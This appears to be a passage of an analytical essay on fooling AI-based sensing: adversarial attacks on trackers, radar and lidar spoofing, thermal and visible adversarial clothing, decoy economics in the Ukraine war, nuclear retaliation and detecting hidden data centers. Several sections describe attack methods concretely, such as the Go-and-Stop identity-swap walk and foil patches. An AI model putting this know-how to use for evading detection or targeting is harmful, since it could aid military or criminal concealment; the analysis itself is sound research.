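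On 20 clips of real driving, misleading the tracker about a car's direction took an average of two to three attacked frames. Attacking three frames this way succeeded nearly 100% of the time, compared with at most 25% for attacks that only hid the car. Because a tracker carries information over from earlier frames, it can tolerate brief missed detections, but a brief error about direction persists.

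These were digital edits to recorded video. *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (Wang, Man and colleagues, 2025) points out that each test involved only one tracked object, and that a printed patch would have to erase one box and create another at once. *PapMOT* (2025) later used a printed patch on a pedestrian to make a tracker assign a new identity within 30 frames, but the patch generally had to stay within about 15 degrees of facing the camera.

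Newer trackers that pass a learned description of each object from frame to frame may be more fragile. In an example from *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026), attackers added computed motion blur or colored stripes to a single frame. The tracker lost the pedestrians' identities in the next frame and had not recovered them 15 frames later. This shows that altering one frame can disrupt tracking in many later frames, but one example doesn't give a success rate.

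The most practical attack may be to walk in a particular way. Wang and colleagues made trackers swap two people's identities without fooling the detector. A tracker usually predicts each person's next position from their recent speed, then matches detections to those predictions with the smallest total error. In the "Go-and-Stop" maneuver, the attacker hurries up behind someone and suddenly stops.

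In a simplified example, a tracker predicts that the attacker will be 10 meters along a path and the other person at 9.5. The attacker has actually stopped at 7, and the other person is at 10.5. Matching each person to their own prediction gives errors of 3 and 1 meters, a total of 4. Swapping them gives errors of 2.5 and 0.5, a total of 3, so the tracker swaps them. Police following the attacker's number on a screen would then be following the other person.

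In simulation, with exact control of the attacker's movements and full knowledge of the tracker, the attack always worked. It succeeded up to 93% of the time against five other trackers. People performing simple versions in the real world succeeded up to 45% of the time, a high rate for an attack that requires no equipment. But the attacker stays in plain view, so a person who watches the video can correct the tracker's mistake.

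### Radar, lidar and voices

Radar gives finders an image that doesn't depend on a target's paint. Zhang and colleagues trained a detector to find and identify ten types of military vehicle in synthetic aperture radar images, and it scored 57 out of 100 on a standard accuracy measure. They then simulated corner reflectors, which are metal plates set at right angles that send a radar pulse back to its source. A reflector one foot wide produces a spot bright enough to obscure nearby objects.

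Reflectors in random places had no effect, but a reflector on each vehicle cut the detector's score from 57 to 32. After the researchers retrained the detector on images with reflectors, it scored 56. They concluded that reflectors are a poor way to hide, both because retraining counters them and because the bright spots attract attention and may lead the finder to send a camera. They added all the reflectors by computer and didn't test larger ones, which they expected could hide a scene completely.

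Spoofing is a more serious threat to radar. A digital radio frequency memory records a radar's pulses and sends back altered copies. According to Zhang and colleagues, these devices can put noise or false objects anywhere in the image, fooling human analysts as well as AI. The hider has to track the radar's position very accurately, and the RAND team left how well this works to a separate study.

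Spoofers can attack a lidar in a similar way. Many self-driving cars carry lidars, which measure distance by timing reflected laser pulses. A false pulse that arrives 100 nanoseconds after the lidar fires looks like an object 15 meters away. Researchers have put false objects into the output of real lidars this way. The attacker needs to aim a laser at the receiver and predict when the lidar will fire, which is harder if the lidar is moving or varies its timing. A camera pointing the same way would not show the false object.

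RAND's test with sound was less encouraging for finders. A speaker-identification model recognized 100 Mandarin speakers with an average accuracy of 82%. Here is how Zhang and colleagues lowered it:

| Change to the recording | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Computed adversarial noise | 70% |
| Plain static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

Reducing the sampling rate, the number of measurements per second, by 10% harmed speaker identification far more than the adversarial attack did, and people couldn't hear the difference. But the comparison was unfair to the attack, which the team had computed to fool a model that transcribes speech. Attacks designed for speaker identification already existed, and one succeeded 70–100% of the time when played through the air, typically in quiet rooms with the loudspeaker next to the microphone.

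The finder might fix the sampling-rate problem by first converting every recording to the same low rate, though the team didn't test this. The crude changes also left statistical traces that set the altered recordings apart from normal ones, while the adversarial noise was much harder to spot.

### Patterns made of heat

*Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) explains why patterns that fool ordinary cameras don't fool thermal ones. An ordinary camera records reflected light, while a thermal camera records the infrared radiation that objects give off. Printed colors therefore mostly disappear in a thermal image, and a hider has to change a surface's temperature or its emissivity, which is how strongly it radiates at a given temperature. Aluminum foil has a low emissivity, so foil on a warm person looks cold.

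In *AdvDyn*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) computed patterns of cold and warm rectangles for people to wear on the upper body. Most of the team works at China's National University of Defense Technology. When added digitally to a public set of thermal images, the pattern hid people from YOLOv5 81% of the time but from the newer YOLOv8 only 24%. The rate was 60% for Faster R-CNN and 50% for DETR, whose designs differ from YOLO's and from each other.

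They then made patches from foil and insulating tape and filmed people wearing them. Indoors, from 2 to 8 meters away and up to 45 degrees to either side, the patch worked 94% of the time. It worked 82% of the time among vegetation and 53% of the time against buildings. Patterns computed for one background did better there but worse elsewhere:

| Pattern | Among vegetation | Against buildings |
|---|---|---|
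| General | 82% | 53% |
| Computed for vegetation | 91% | 31% |
| Computed for buildings | 69% | 80% |

A soldier who walks from a wood into a town would need to change patterns, so Chen and colleagues built a panel of 24 cells whose emissivity changes with a small voltage. With the right pattern for each place, the panel hid people 82% of the time among vegetation and 56% against buildings. The second figure is barely better than the general foil patch, so the results don't yet justify the added electronics.

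The panel's cells can differ in emissivity by 0.32, which produced an apparent temperature difference of 2 to 3 °C. A thermal camera also records heat that a surface reflects from its surroundings, so roughly:

apparent difference = difference in emissivity × (surface temperature − temperature of surroundings)

By that formula, the surface must have been 6 to 9 °C warmer than its surroundings. If both were equally warm, the pattern would vanish, but the wearer would also be harder to see.

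### One outfit for two cameras

Clothing can now fool ordinary and thermal cameras together, which the thermal patches cannot do. In their 2022 study, RAND researchers expected a finder with several types of sensor to defeat most adversarial attacks. To make the clothing, Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, divided a shirt and trousers into 2.5-centimeter squares. Each square is either printed fabric, which affects the ordinary camera, or thin aluminum film, which affects both. They computed the colors and the placement of the film together.

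Detectors can combine the two images at different stages. Early fusion merges the images before analysis, middle fusion merges the features that a network extracts from each, and late fusion merges the two sets of boxes. A finder can also run separate detectors. In simulation, clothing computed for each type of system hid the wearer 99.6% of the time on average. For the physical test, five volunteers took part in 116 videos, filmed from all sides at 2 to 15 meters, indoors and outdoors, from morning to nightfall:

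| System | Missed in ordinary clothes | Missed in adversarial clothes |
|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | 15.2% | 73.5% |
| Middle fusion | 19.6% | 76.5% |
| Late fusion | 15.3% | 79.2% |
| Ordinary camera alone | 9.4% | 61.2% |
| Thermal camera alone | 11.6% | 64.4% |

The systems that merged the two images missed the wearer more often than the detector for either camera alone did. The merged systems and the single-camera detectors are different models, so merging may not be the cause, but adding a thermal camera doesn't guarantee a more robust system.

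Keeping the detectors separate might help the finder. If the two cameras' misses were independent, both would miss the wearer in 0.612 × 0.644 = 39% of image pairs. Zhu and colleagues report only the separate rates, so the actual figure could be anywhere from 26%, if the misses overlap as little as possible, to 61%, if they overlap completely.

A finder can't count on the hider preparing for the wrong system either. In simulation, clothing computed only for the early-fusion detector hid the wearer from the late-fusion detector 11% of the time and from the separate detectors 1% of the time. But clothing computed for all four systems together hid the wearer from each of them at least 96% of the time, and from four systems it wasn't designed for 76–99% of the time. Eight published defenses, including adversarial training, left the attack's success rate at 70% or more.

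These rates are for single pairs of images. If ten looks were independent, clothing with a 71% success rate would have a 3% chance of escaping all of them. The clothing can therefore hide its wearer reliably only if the detector's misses cluster or the finder looks only briefly.

### Any sensor, most sensors or all of them

A finder with several detectors has to decide how many must agree before it reports a target. Suppose three sensors each detect 80% of real targets and raise false alarms at 5% of empty places, and their errors are independent. In the last two columns, a hider either makes one sensor miss the target every time or plants a fake that one sensor always reports:

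| Rule | Targets missed | False alarms | Missed if one sensor is blind | Fakes reported if one sensor is fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any sensor | 0.8% | 14.3% | 4% | 100% |
| At least two | 10.4% | 0.7% | 36% | 9.8% |
| All three | 48.8% | 0.01% | 100% | 0.25% |

The rule for combining the sensors works like a detection threshold. Reporting whatever any sensor finds protects best against concealment and worst against spoofing, and requiring all three to agree has the opposite effect. A hider who knows the rule can choose the tactic it protects against least.

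Weighting the evidence avoids some of this. With the figures above, a sensor is 16 times as likely to report a target where there is one as where there isn't (80% ÷ 5%). The absence of a report is about a fifth as likely at a target as at an empty place (20% ÷ 95%). The finder multiplies the initial odds by these ratios. If one place in 1,000 contains a target, reports from all three sensors raise the chance to about 80%. If the camera doesn't report a target but the other two sensors do, the chance rises to only 5%.

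The finder can also adjust the weights to the conditions. If fog cuts the camera's detection rate to 20%, its failure to detect anything is only weak evidence that nothing is there, and the same two reports raise the chance to about 18%. But multiplying the ratios is valid only if the sensors err independently. If the same disguise defeats two cameras, the finder will count the same mistake twice.

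Zhang and colleagues think majority voting may be too simple for real use. They recommend that the finder's software keep a running model of every object and match each new detection to it, regardless of the detector's label. Geist's case for hiders rests on this matching problem, which is NP-hard, though approximations often solve it well.

### The Uber crash

An accident that involved no attempt at deception shows why the running model matters. On the evening of March 18, 2018, an experimental self-driving Uber car struck and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had lidar, radar and a camera. Zhang and colleagues reconstruct the failure from the report by the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigated the crash.

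The system began detecting the woman at least 5.6 seconds before impact, but it changed its classification of her at least six times. With each change, it discarded the record of where she had been. Whenever it classified her as "other", it treated her as stationary. The camera didn't detect her until two seconds before the crash. By the time the system identified her correctly, it had too little history to predict that she would cross the car's path.

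Zhang and colleagues conclude that two of the three sensors failed to correctly identify a woman pushing a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk, so a majority vote would have failed as well. Such a pedestrian was unusual for more than one sensor. Even sensors that work on different physical principles can therefore fail together, particularly if engineers trained their models on similar scenes.

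Still, the sensors had detected something in the road several seconds before the crash, and the more basic fault was that the software discarded this information. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes, and the safety board reports that the new version would have prevented the collision. Braking for anything that any sensor detected might also have saved her, but a car with that rule would often brake for false alarms.

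### The cost of hiding from everything

If a hider has an 80% chance of fooling each of three sensors, and these chances are independent, the chance of fooling all three is 0.8³, or 51%. Each additional sensor lowers that chance and makes a disguise more work to design and test.

The added cost can be small when the sensors are similar. A tailor made the clothing that fools both an ordinary camera and a thermal camera from printed cloth and cheap aluminum film. Fooling radar as well would be harder. The aluminum squares that make a person look cold to a thermal camera would not hide the person from radar and might produce a stronger echo, because aluminum reflects radar strongly. A truck's crew would also have to cool its engine and exhaust and stay off the radio. No published test has shown computed patterns hiding a moving vehicle from a camera, a thermal camera and a radar at the same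 time.

Older methods of hiding can defeat several sensors at once without any computation. A tunnel blocks visible-light cameras, thermal cameras and radar. An army truck disguised as a dump truck looks like one in ordinary light, has a warm engine in the same place, and returns much the same radar echo. More sensors help only if one of them records something that gives the truck away, such as a journey that began at a military depot.

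## Are decoys cheaper to make than to check?

Adding sensors gives a finder more reports, and somebody has to act on each one. Decoys exploit this by using up the finder's attention, time and weapons. A better detector can defeat concealment, but a decoy can work even against an accurate one, because a detector that has learned a launcher's shape will also report a good copy.

### Ninety decoys and ten launchers

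In the earlier example of a satellite search, the detector flagged 95% of the 10 launchers and raised about 1,000 false alarms. Suppose the hider now sets out 90 decoys, each with a 0.8 chance of passing as a launcher:

- Launchers reported: 0.95 × 10 = 9.5
- Decoys reported: 0.8 × 90 = 72
- Share of these reports that are real launchers: 9.5 ÷ 81.5 ≈ 12%

The decoys matter most after a second filter has removed most ordinary false alarms. Suppose the filter removes 99 of every 100 but can't tell a decoy from a launcher. The decoys then reduce the share of remaining reports that are real from about half to about a tenth.

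Finding every launcher would again barely help, so the finder has to get better at telling decoys from real launchers. If each decoy's chance of passing as a launcher fell to 0.1, about half of the reports caused by launchers or decoys would be of real launchers.

The protection the decoys give depends on how many shots the finder has. A finder with 20 missiles and no way to choose among the 81 or so launchers and decoys on its list would hit 2.3 launchers on average. If it had 100 cheap attack drones instead, it could hit everything on the list, so the decoys would give no protection.

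### When a decoy pays for itself

If the hider's aim is to make the enemy waste money, a decoy pays when:

chance that it draws a shot × price of the shot > price of the decoy

Russia's decoy drones were at first much cheaper to make than to check. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes two kinds, the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya. Both carry a Luneburg lens, which reflects radar waves back toward their source and makes a small drone look on radar like an armed Shahed, the Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia now builds as the Geran. Maurin, who served in a command post in Pokrovsk and has since founded a decoy company, says the decoys cost under $10,000 each. A Western surface-to-air missile costs several hundred thousand to several million dollars.

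Here is how often a $10,000 decoy would have to draw a shot to pay for itself, with two missile prices from that range and the $2,500 that Maurin gives for Ukraine's Sting interceptor drone:

| Shot | Price | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|
| Expensive missile | $4,000,000 | 0.25% |
| Cheaper missile | $400,000 | 2.5% |
| Sting interceptor drone | $2,500 | Can't pay |

Even if every decoy drew a Sting, a $10,000 decoy would cost Russia four times what the Sting cost Ukraine. But $10,000 is an upper limit, and a $2,000 decoy could cost slightly less than the Sting used against it.

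Countries without cheap interceptors still spend far more to shoot down a drone than it costs to send one. When Shahed and Gerbera drones crossed into Poland in September 2025, NATO sent up fighters, including F-35s. Some of the drones cost as little as $10,000, while Poland spends millions on interceptions, according to Snake Island Institute's *Defense Tech Monthly* (2025).

A cheap interceptor also reduces the need to check which drones are decoys. Suppose an armed drone that gets through does $200,000 of damage, and an interceptor reliably stops it. A $2,500 interceptor is then worth sending whenever the chance that the drone is armed exceeds 1.25%. Well over a third of the drones are armed, so a defender with enough Stings can shoot at every one.

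But the price comparison leaves out the crews' time. Suppose chasing a decoy lets an armed drone through 10% of the time. That adds an average of $20,000 in damage to the $2,500 interceptor, so the $10,000 decoy again costs the defender more than the attacker. Decoys can also collect information. An expert quoted in Ukrinform's *Enemy now using more decoy drones than Shaheds* said Russia used them to locate Ukraine's radars, missile systems and mobile air-defense teams. Ukraine has since captured a Gerbera with two cameras for spotting interceptors.

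### Decoys in the attacks on Ukraine

In late 2024, one Russian factory was making about 40 decoys and 10 armed drones a day, according to ABC News' *Operation False Target*. Decoys may have made up as much as 60% of the drones launched that November, according to a British assessment reported by The Washington Times (2024). *Ukrainian Air Force reveals tactics of Russian drone attacks on Ukraine* (Romanenko, 2025) reports that a Ukrainian Air Force spokesman put the share at half in February 2025.

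Later figures are more precise. Anokhin (2026), in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, compiled Ukraine's official counts, and Institute for Science and International Security's *Monthly Analysis Of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* has the numbers for April 2026:

| Month | Drones launched | Armed | Decoys | Decoy share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
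| October 2025 | 5,298 | 3,063 | 2,235 | 42% |
| November 2025 | 5,447 | 3,355 | 2,092 | 38% |
| December 2025 | 5,131 | 3,065 | 2,066 | 40% |
| April 2026 | 6,583 | 4,335 | 2,248 | 34% |

The decoys' share fell because Russia launched 41% more armed drones. It also launched more decoys in April than in December, so the falling share doesn't show that cheap interceptors had made decoys less worthwhile.

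Russia uses decoys most heavily in big raids. On the night of December 5–6, 2025, 353 of 653 drones (54%) were decoys, while in small, targeted attacks the share can be as low as 20%. The big raids had a poor hit rate. On December 26–27, only 25 of 300 armed drones (8%) hit anything, compared with 70–80% in some attacks by 100 to 200 drones.

That comparison isn't a fair test of decoys, though it looks bad for them. Many big raids go deep into Ukraine, and they usually accompany missiles. Anokhin thinks their main purpose is to exhaust the air defenses so that more of the missiles get through. A proper test would compare raids with similar routes and missiles but different shares of decoys, and nobody seems to have published one.

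Cheap interceptors changed what Russia built. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that Ukraine's interceptor drones had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones by May 2026. Russia then turned to jet-powered drones, which are harder to catch. It launched about 350 in June, 1,500 in July and more than 4,000 in October. In one week in late November, Ukraine shot down 77% of the jet drones and neutralized 91% of the others (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*). The others probably include decoys, so the two rates don't compare armed drones directly. Still, when a defender can afford to shoot at everything, it makes sense for the attacker to spend money on speed instead of disguise.

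Russia has also put dummy missiles on real drones. Some Gerans carry a real R-60 air-to-air missile to threaten the aircraft that hunt them, and within four months of the first one, others were carrying dummies, according to CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran*. An adviser to Ukraine's defense minister, quoted in Kyiv Post's *Russia Fits Fake Missiles on Shahed Drones to Mislead Ukrainian Defenses*, said the dummies were meant to intimidate pilots and attract interceptors. For pilots to take the dummies seriously, a few drones have to carry real missiles.

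The Luneburg lens fools a radar, and therefore the people and software that rely on the radar. This is strong evidence that decoys can waste a defender's ammunition, but weak evidence that they fool trained image detectors. The dummy missiles are meant for human pilots to see, and the reports don't describe how pilots have reacted.

### Dummy tanks and mannequins

Armies have long used decoys on the ground. Finabel (2025), a European army cooperation body, mentions the wooden "Quaker guns" of the US Civil War. *To Survive, Deceive* (Hémez, 2021) begins with a famous photograph from the deception before D-Day, in which four men carry what looks like a 30-ton Sherman tank.

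It can take the finder months to learn how well decoys worked. During NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo, Serbian forces set out dummy tanks, guns and bridges, and NATO pilots mostly stayed above 15,000 feet. When the campaign ended, the Pentagon said NATO had hit about 120 tanks. NATO's review that September confirmed 93 successful strikes on tanks. Newsweek reported the following year that a US Air Force team searching on the ground had found only 14 destroyed tanks.

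Decoys can't explain that whole gap, because pilots sometimes hit the same tank twice and the Serbs had time to tow damaged tanks away. The dummies in Kosovo fooled people rather than software, since pilots and analysts interpreted the images themselves.

Dummies now have to fool sensors as well as the eye. Brüggmann (2026) reports in *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg* that Russia has imported about €110 million worth of inflatable dummy aircraft, tanks, air-defense systems and other weapons, mostly from China, under a customs code that suggests plastic sheeting. Such inflatables, according to Brüggmann, can now imitate the heat and radio emissions of real vehicles and deceive radar. Ukraine has improved its dummies too. Some of its dummy M777 howitzers have had solar-powered heaters in the barrel and launchers that make smoke as if the gun had fired. In September 2025, Russian sources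 released video of a drone striking a dummy M777, presumably believing the gun was real. The video doesn't show whether a pilot or software chose the target.

A dummy can also take advantage of searchers' habit of stopping once they find something. In December 2026, Ukraine's 42nd Brigade found a fake Kozerog mobile launcher standing in plain view. The brigade's spokesman explained in Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* that when Russian artillery fires, Ukrainian drone operators search for the gun and find the dummy, while the real weapon sits nearby under much better camouflage. Russian troops did the same with a wrecked tank, which they disguised as the one that had just fired.

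This trick seems to work better against people than against detectors, which keep searching after the first find. Once operators know the habit, they can also use the dummy to work out roughly where to look for the real gun.

Mannequins have fooled people. Early in the war, Russian tanks shelled a Ukrainian trench near Kharkiv where mannequins stood as decoys, according to an article in War on the Rocks. In September 2026, Lenta.ru relayed a Russian officer's account of soldiers entering Kostiantynivka with mannequins in camouflage. He said the trick had helped the advance, but he was describing his own side's success, and it isn't clear who or what the mannequins fooled.

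That November, Russian forces put mannequins in military gear along roads in occupied territory to look like mobile air-defense teams. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026) quotes analysts who called it "likely an attempt to counter AI-powered drones". There is no report that the mannequins fooled a drone.

Using mannequins to fake a defensive position is reasonable, because a person-detector trained on ordinary video would probably report a mannequin in uniform, though a thermal camera might show that it was cold. If a fake position costs $600, it costs the attacker more than the defender on average when it has more than a one-in-ten chance of drawing an attack by a $6,000 Hornet. The mannequins might also work without drawing any attacks, if operators avoid a road that seems well defended.

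### What a check is worth

A finder without the resources to shoot at everything can spend some of them on looking more closely. The economist Joshua Gans studied this choice in *Calibrated Bait* (2026), using computer security as the example. A defender mixes fake passwords with real ones and gets an alert when an intruder uses a fake. The defender wants the fakes to look just tempting enough to use. But Gans shows that intruders have the most to gain from testing a password when they are undecided about using it.

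The same logic applies to launchers. In a made-up example, destroying a launcher is worth $1 million to the finder, and a missile costs $100,000. Firing breaks even when 10% of the reports are real. A perfect check lets the finder fire only at launchers, and this is the most it should pay for one:

| Share of reports that are real | Best choice without a check | Value of a perfect check |
|---|---|---|
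| 2% | Hold fire | $18,000 |
| 10% | Either | $90,000 |
| 12% | Fire | $88,000 |
| 50% | Fire | $50,000 |
| 90% | Fire | $10,000 |

A hider with 90 decoys and 10 launchers has therefore made checking almost as valuable as it can be. The finder will skip the check if it costs more than $90,000, and the decoys will draw missiles. At $50,000, the finder will check, and the decoys will draw no missiles unless the hider cuts the number that pass until half of the reports are real. At $10,000, nine in ten would have to be real. The finder benefits even if it never checks, because the option alone limits how many decoys the hider can use.

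The hider's other choice is to add decoys until the finder gives up. For 10 launchers, this takes about 170 convincing decoys if each check costs $50,000, and about 890 if each check costs $10,000.

So the cost of checking matters at least as much as the cost of the decoy. Near the front, a small drone can take a second look for very little money. Checking a site hundreds of kilometers behind the lines costs far more, and the delay may let a mobile launcher leave before the finder is sure it is real.

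### Is deception replacing concealment?

Maurin argues that armies should give the enemy false things to see, because sensors cover the battlefield and concealment alone no longer protects moving troops. On his first mission in Pokrovsk, in January 2025, he made a fake radio call for help from a trench that the Russians might have captured. Two minutes later, a Ukrainian drone showed two soldiers coming out of a bunker and searching the trench, along with an unarmed third person, apparently a prisoner. The call cost nothing and revealed who held the position.

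He wants armies to aim such tricks at the whole automated chain that collects, classifies and acts on sensor data, as well as at the enemy commander. By contrast, Ryan and Singer (2025) explain in *The Future of Deception in War* that American doctrine normally treats the enemy's sensors as a way of getting a false story to a decision-maker. But if a drone picks its own target, a decoy needs to fool only the detector, so a crude fake that no officer would believe might be good enough.

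The radio call fooled people, but Maurin describes the effect on automated classifiers as "my proposal, not an observed result". He also has a stake in the answer, because his company, Fog Defence, develops decoys that imitate the signatures of military units.

Others without that interest have reached similar conclusions about troops on the ground. An article on small-unit deception in Small Wars Journal argues that American soldiers must assume the enemy is always watching, and that hiding better won't be enough. Trevithick reported in *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army* (October 2026) that deception was becoming a primary task for uncrewed platforms in the Army's new concept of operations. The Army already distinguishes physical decoys, which mislead analysts, from false emissions, which mimic the signals of real targets (U.S. Army, *Like Moths to a False Flame*).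 These plans show that the Army takes deception seriously, but they aren't evidence that it works against AI.

Maurin is probably right that deception is becoming more useful, but the claim that concealment is failing is overstated. The fake Kozerog was useful only because the real weapon was well hidden. If both had been in the open, a Ukrainian unit with two drones could have hit both. The army trucks that pass as dump trucks are also concealed, and they attract no attention.

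### Once the finder knows the fake

Maurin accepts the usual objection to decoys, that the finder will learn to recognize them. A fake signature may work while it is unfamiliar, but a system trained on confirmed examples will label it as a fake.

The clearest example comes from computer security, where defenders set up decoy machines to attract intruders. Researchers whom Gans cites identified 7,605 of them across the internet in 2018. Testing a computer automatically takes almost no effort, and the same test can expose every decoy that shares a telltale response.

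Physical decoys are harder to check. Snake Island Institute found that both armies were using several sensors, databases, AI recognition and analysis of how objects behave to identify decoys. As of September 2025, however, fully automatic recognition was not yet possible, and human judgment was still decisive. That may have changed, as models have improved quickly since then.

AI could help the hider by making each decoy different. This should work best for radio traffic, which a fog-of-war machine could rewrite every night at almost no cost. A spoofer's false echoes are also easy to vary. A finder that has learned one night's pattern may then see little that matches it the next night.

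Variety helps less with rubber tanks. AI can design a hundred paint schemes, but every version must still look like a tank and is still light and hollow. The finder can look for things all the fakes lack, such as deep tracks in the mud, a moving crew or regular deliveries of fuel, instead of memorizing each design. The hider can add some of these, but each addition makes the decoy more expensive. If a plain dummy costs $5,000, it costs the hider less than it costs the attacker when it has more than an 83% chance of drawing a $6,000 drone. On a $20,000 robotic chassis, it would cost more than the drone even if it always drew an attack, though it might still be worth having if it saved a real howitzer.

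There is no public field test of AI-varied decoys against a detector that engineers keep retraining, so we don't know how long variety would protect the hider. My guess is that the protection would last longest for radio, and not very long for anything a drone can fly up to.

Russia has found a simpler way to make recognition less useful by arming its decoys. Rushton (2026) reports in *Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks* that, according to Ukrainian military intelligence, Russia has enlarged the Gerbera and given it a 25-kilogram warhead and a range of 1,200 kilometers. Some of the older decoys also carried small explosive charges. If an armed Gerbera does $100,000 of damage on average, a $2,500 interceptor is worth sending whenever more than 2.5% of Gerberas are armed. Above that level, a detector that recognizes a Gerbera but can't tell whether it is armed won't save Ukraine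 an interceptor.

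## What this means for monitoring weapons and computing facilities

A defender that has plenty of cheap interceptors and shoots at everything can manage with a mediocre detector. Other finders may need a much better detector or can manage with a much worse one, depending on how many of the hidden objects they have to find.

### Finding everything or finding one thing

A country that wants to disarm a nuclear enemy must find every missile. A treaty monitor who suspects cheating needs to find only one violation. If the finder has a chance *p* of finding each of *n* hidden objects, and the result for one has no bearing on the others:

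chance of finding all of them = *p*ⁿ

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Task | Chance of finding each | Hidden objects | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disarming strike | 95% | 100 launchers | 0.6% |
| Treaty monitoring | 30% | 5 sites | 83% |

A detector that finds each site 95% of the time is far too unreliable for the strike, but it would almost certainly find at least one of five sites, which is all a treaty monitor needs. More hidden sites make the monitor's task easier and the attacker's harder, because the attacker must find every one. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) cites the International Atomic Energy Agency's target of about 90% for detecting significant diversions of nuclear material. With five hidden sites, a monitor would reach that target by finding each one 37% of the time.

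Both formulas assume that misses are independent, but real misses often share a cause. Suppose a type of netting defeats the detector either everywhere or nowhere. With the same rates per object, the attacker would find all 100 launchers 95% of the time, and the monitor would find a site only 30% of the time. A missile force is therefore better off hiding its launchers in many different ways, while a treaty cheat should use its most reliable disguise on every site.

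### Nuclear retaliation

In an interview released by the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argue that AI probably won't end secure retaliation, a country's ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating strike of its own.

They accept that AI could greatly reduce the area an attacker has to search. For instance, China parades its mobile launchers through Beijing, and anyone can train a detector on the pictures. But the hider can hang nets over roads, build decoys or drive its launchers faster, none of which takes advanced technology. In a crisis, it could also attack the attacker's satellites. Submarines are harder to find than launchers, and a navy can create decoys by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. A single submarine that escapes may carry as many as 200 warheads.

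Their most persuasive point is that nobody can test a disarming strike in advance. To be 95% sure that a detector finds at least 99.9% of launchers, a country would have to find about 3,000 in a row without a miss, all hidden as they would be in a war. No enemy has that many launchers or would cooperate with such a test.

Missile defense weakens the argument somewhat, because the attacker no longer has to find every launcher. If it has a 95% chance of finding each of 100 launchers and shoots down 80% of the missiles fired by the rest, each launcher has a 1% chance of getting a missile through. The attacker's chance of escaping retaliation is then 37%, compared with 0.6% without missile defense. Few leaders would accept even those odds, and Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect defenses to remain at a disadvantage because decoys cost less than interceptors. They consider a cyberattack on the enemy's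 command networks more plausible, since even delaying retaliation would give the attacker time to hunt down surviving launchers, but an attacker can't safely rehearse a cyberattack either.

The opposing worry is that leaders may act because they believe AI has made a disarming strike possible, whether or not it has. Suppose a president hears that new software finds each launcher 99.9% of the time. For 100 launchers, that implies a 90% chance of finding them all. If the true rate is 95%, the chance is 0.6%. The US Air Force's overconfident missile recognizer shows how easily this mistake could happen.

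The threatened side can make the same mistake. Winter-Levy points out that a country's use of AI to analyze intelligence could be nearly invisible to its enemies, who may then assume the worst and put missiles on higher alert or authorize commanders in advance to fire them. As Lonergan writes, a deterrent depends on how the adversary perceives it. Winter-Levy and Lalwani also warn that calling AI a "wonder weapon" could make nuclear competition worse.

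The case that AI can't reliably disarm a nuclear power is strong and agrees with Geist's, but there is less reason to think everyone will believe it. The inability to test such an attack beforehand should restrain a leader who is considering one out of ambition, but it does much less to reassure a leader who fears losing the whole arsenal by waiting.

### What gives a data center away

Treaty monitoring is the easier task, and proposals to limit AI development depend on it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a group of countries in limiting the size of AI training runs. A state that wanted to cheat would need a hidden data center. Researchers measure the size of such data centers in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia AI chip.

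A large site is conspicuous while it is under construction, and once it runs, it draws a lot of power day and night. Nearly all that power turns into heat, which the operator has to get rid of. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, describe how the signs fade as a site gets smaller:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Much larger buildings |
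| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Almost anywhere |

A building for 10,000 chips needs only about 2,000 square meters. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is suspicious. A site with 100 chips fits in a 12-meter shipping container.

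The research group Epoch AI locates large data centers without their owners' cooperation. According to its *Methodology*, staff find candidates through news reports, satellite images and earlier research. They then look for permits and company disclosures, and estimate each site's power and computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that a data center's chillers both reveal the site and help show its size. For example, if a picture shows 100 chillers that can each remove 1.4 megawatts of heat, the site can run at no more than about 140 megawatts, enough for roughly 100,000 H100s.

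The map was far from complete even though these companies weren't trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that the sites Epoch AI had identified held 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI was looking only for the largest sites. It told 404 Media (*Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*) that the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant share of AI computing.

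In 2025, Joshua Clymer built a classifier for satellite images that recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all four below that size, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they base their estimate of what satellites can reliably find on this one small study. The study also didn't test the classifier on sites that anyone was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a state actively conceals a site, nobody can rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger size would be difficult to hide.

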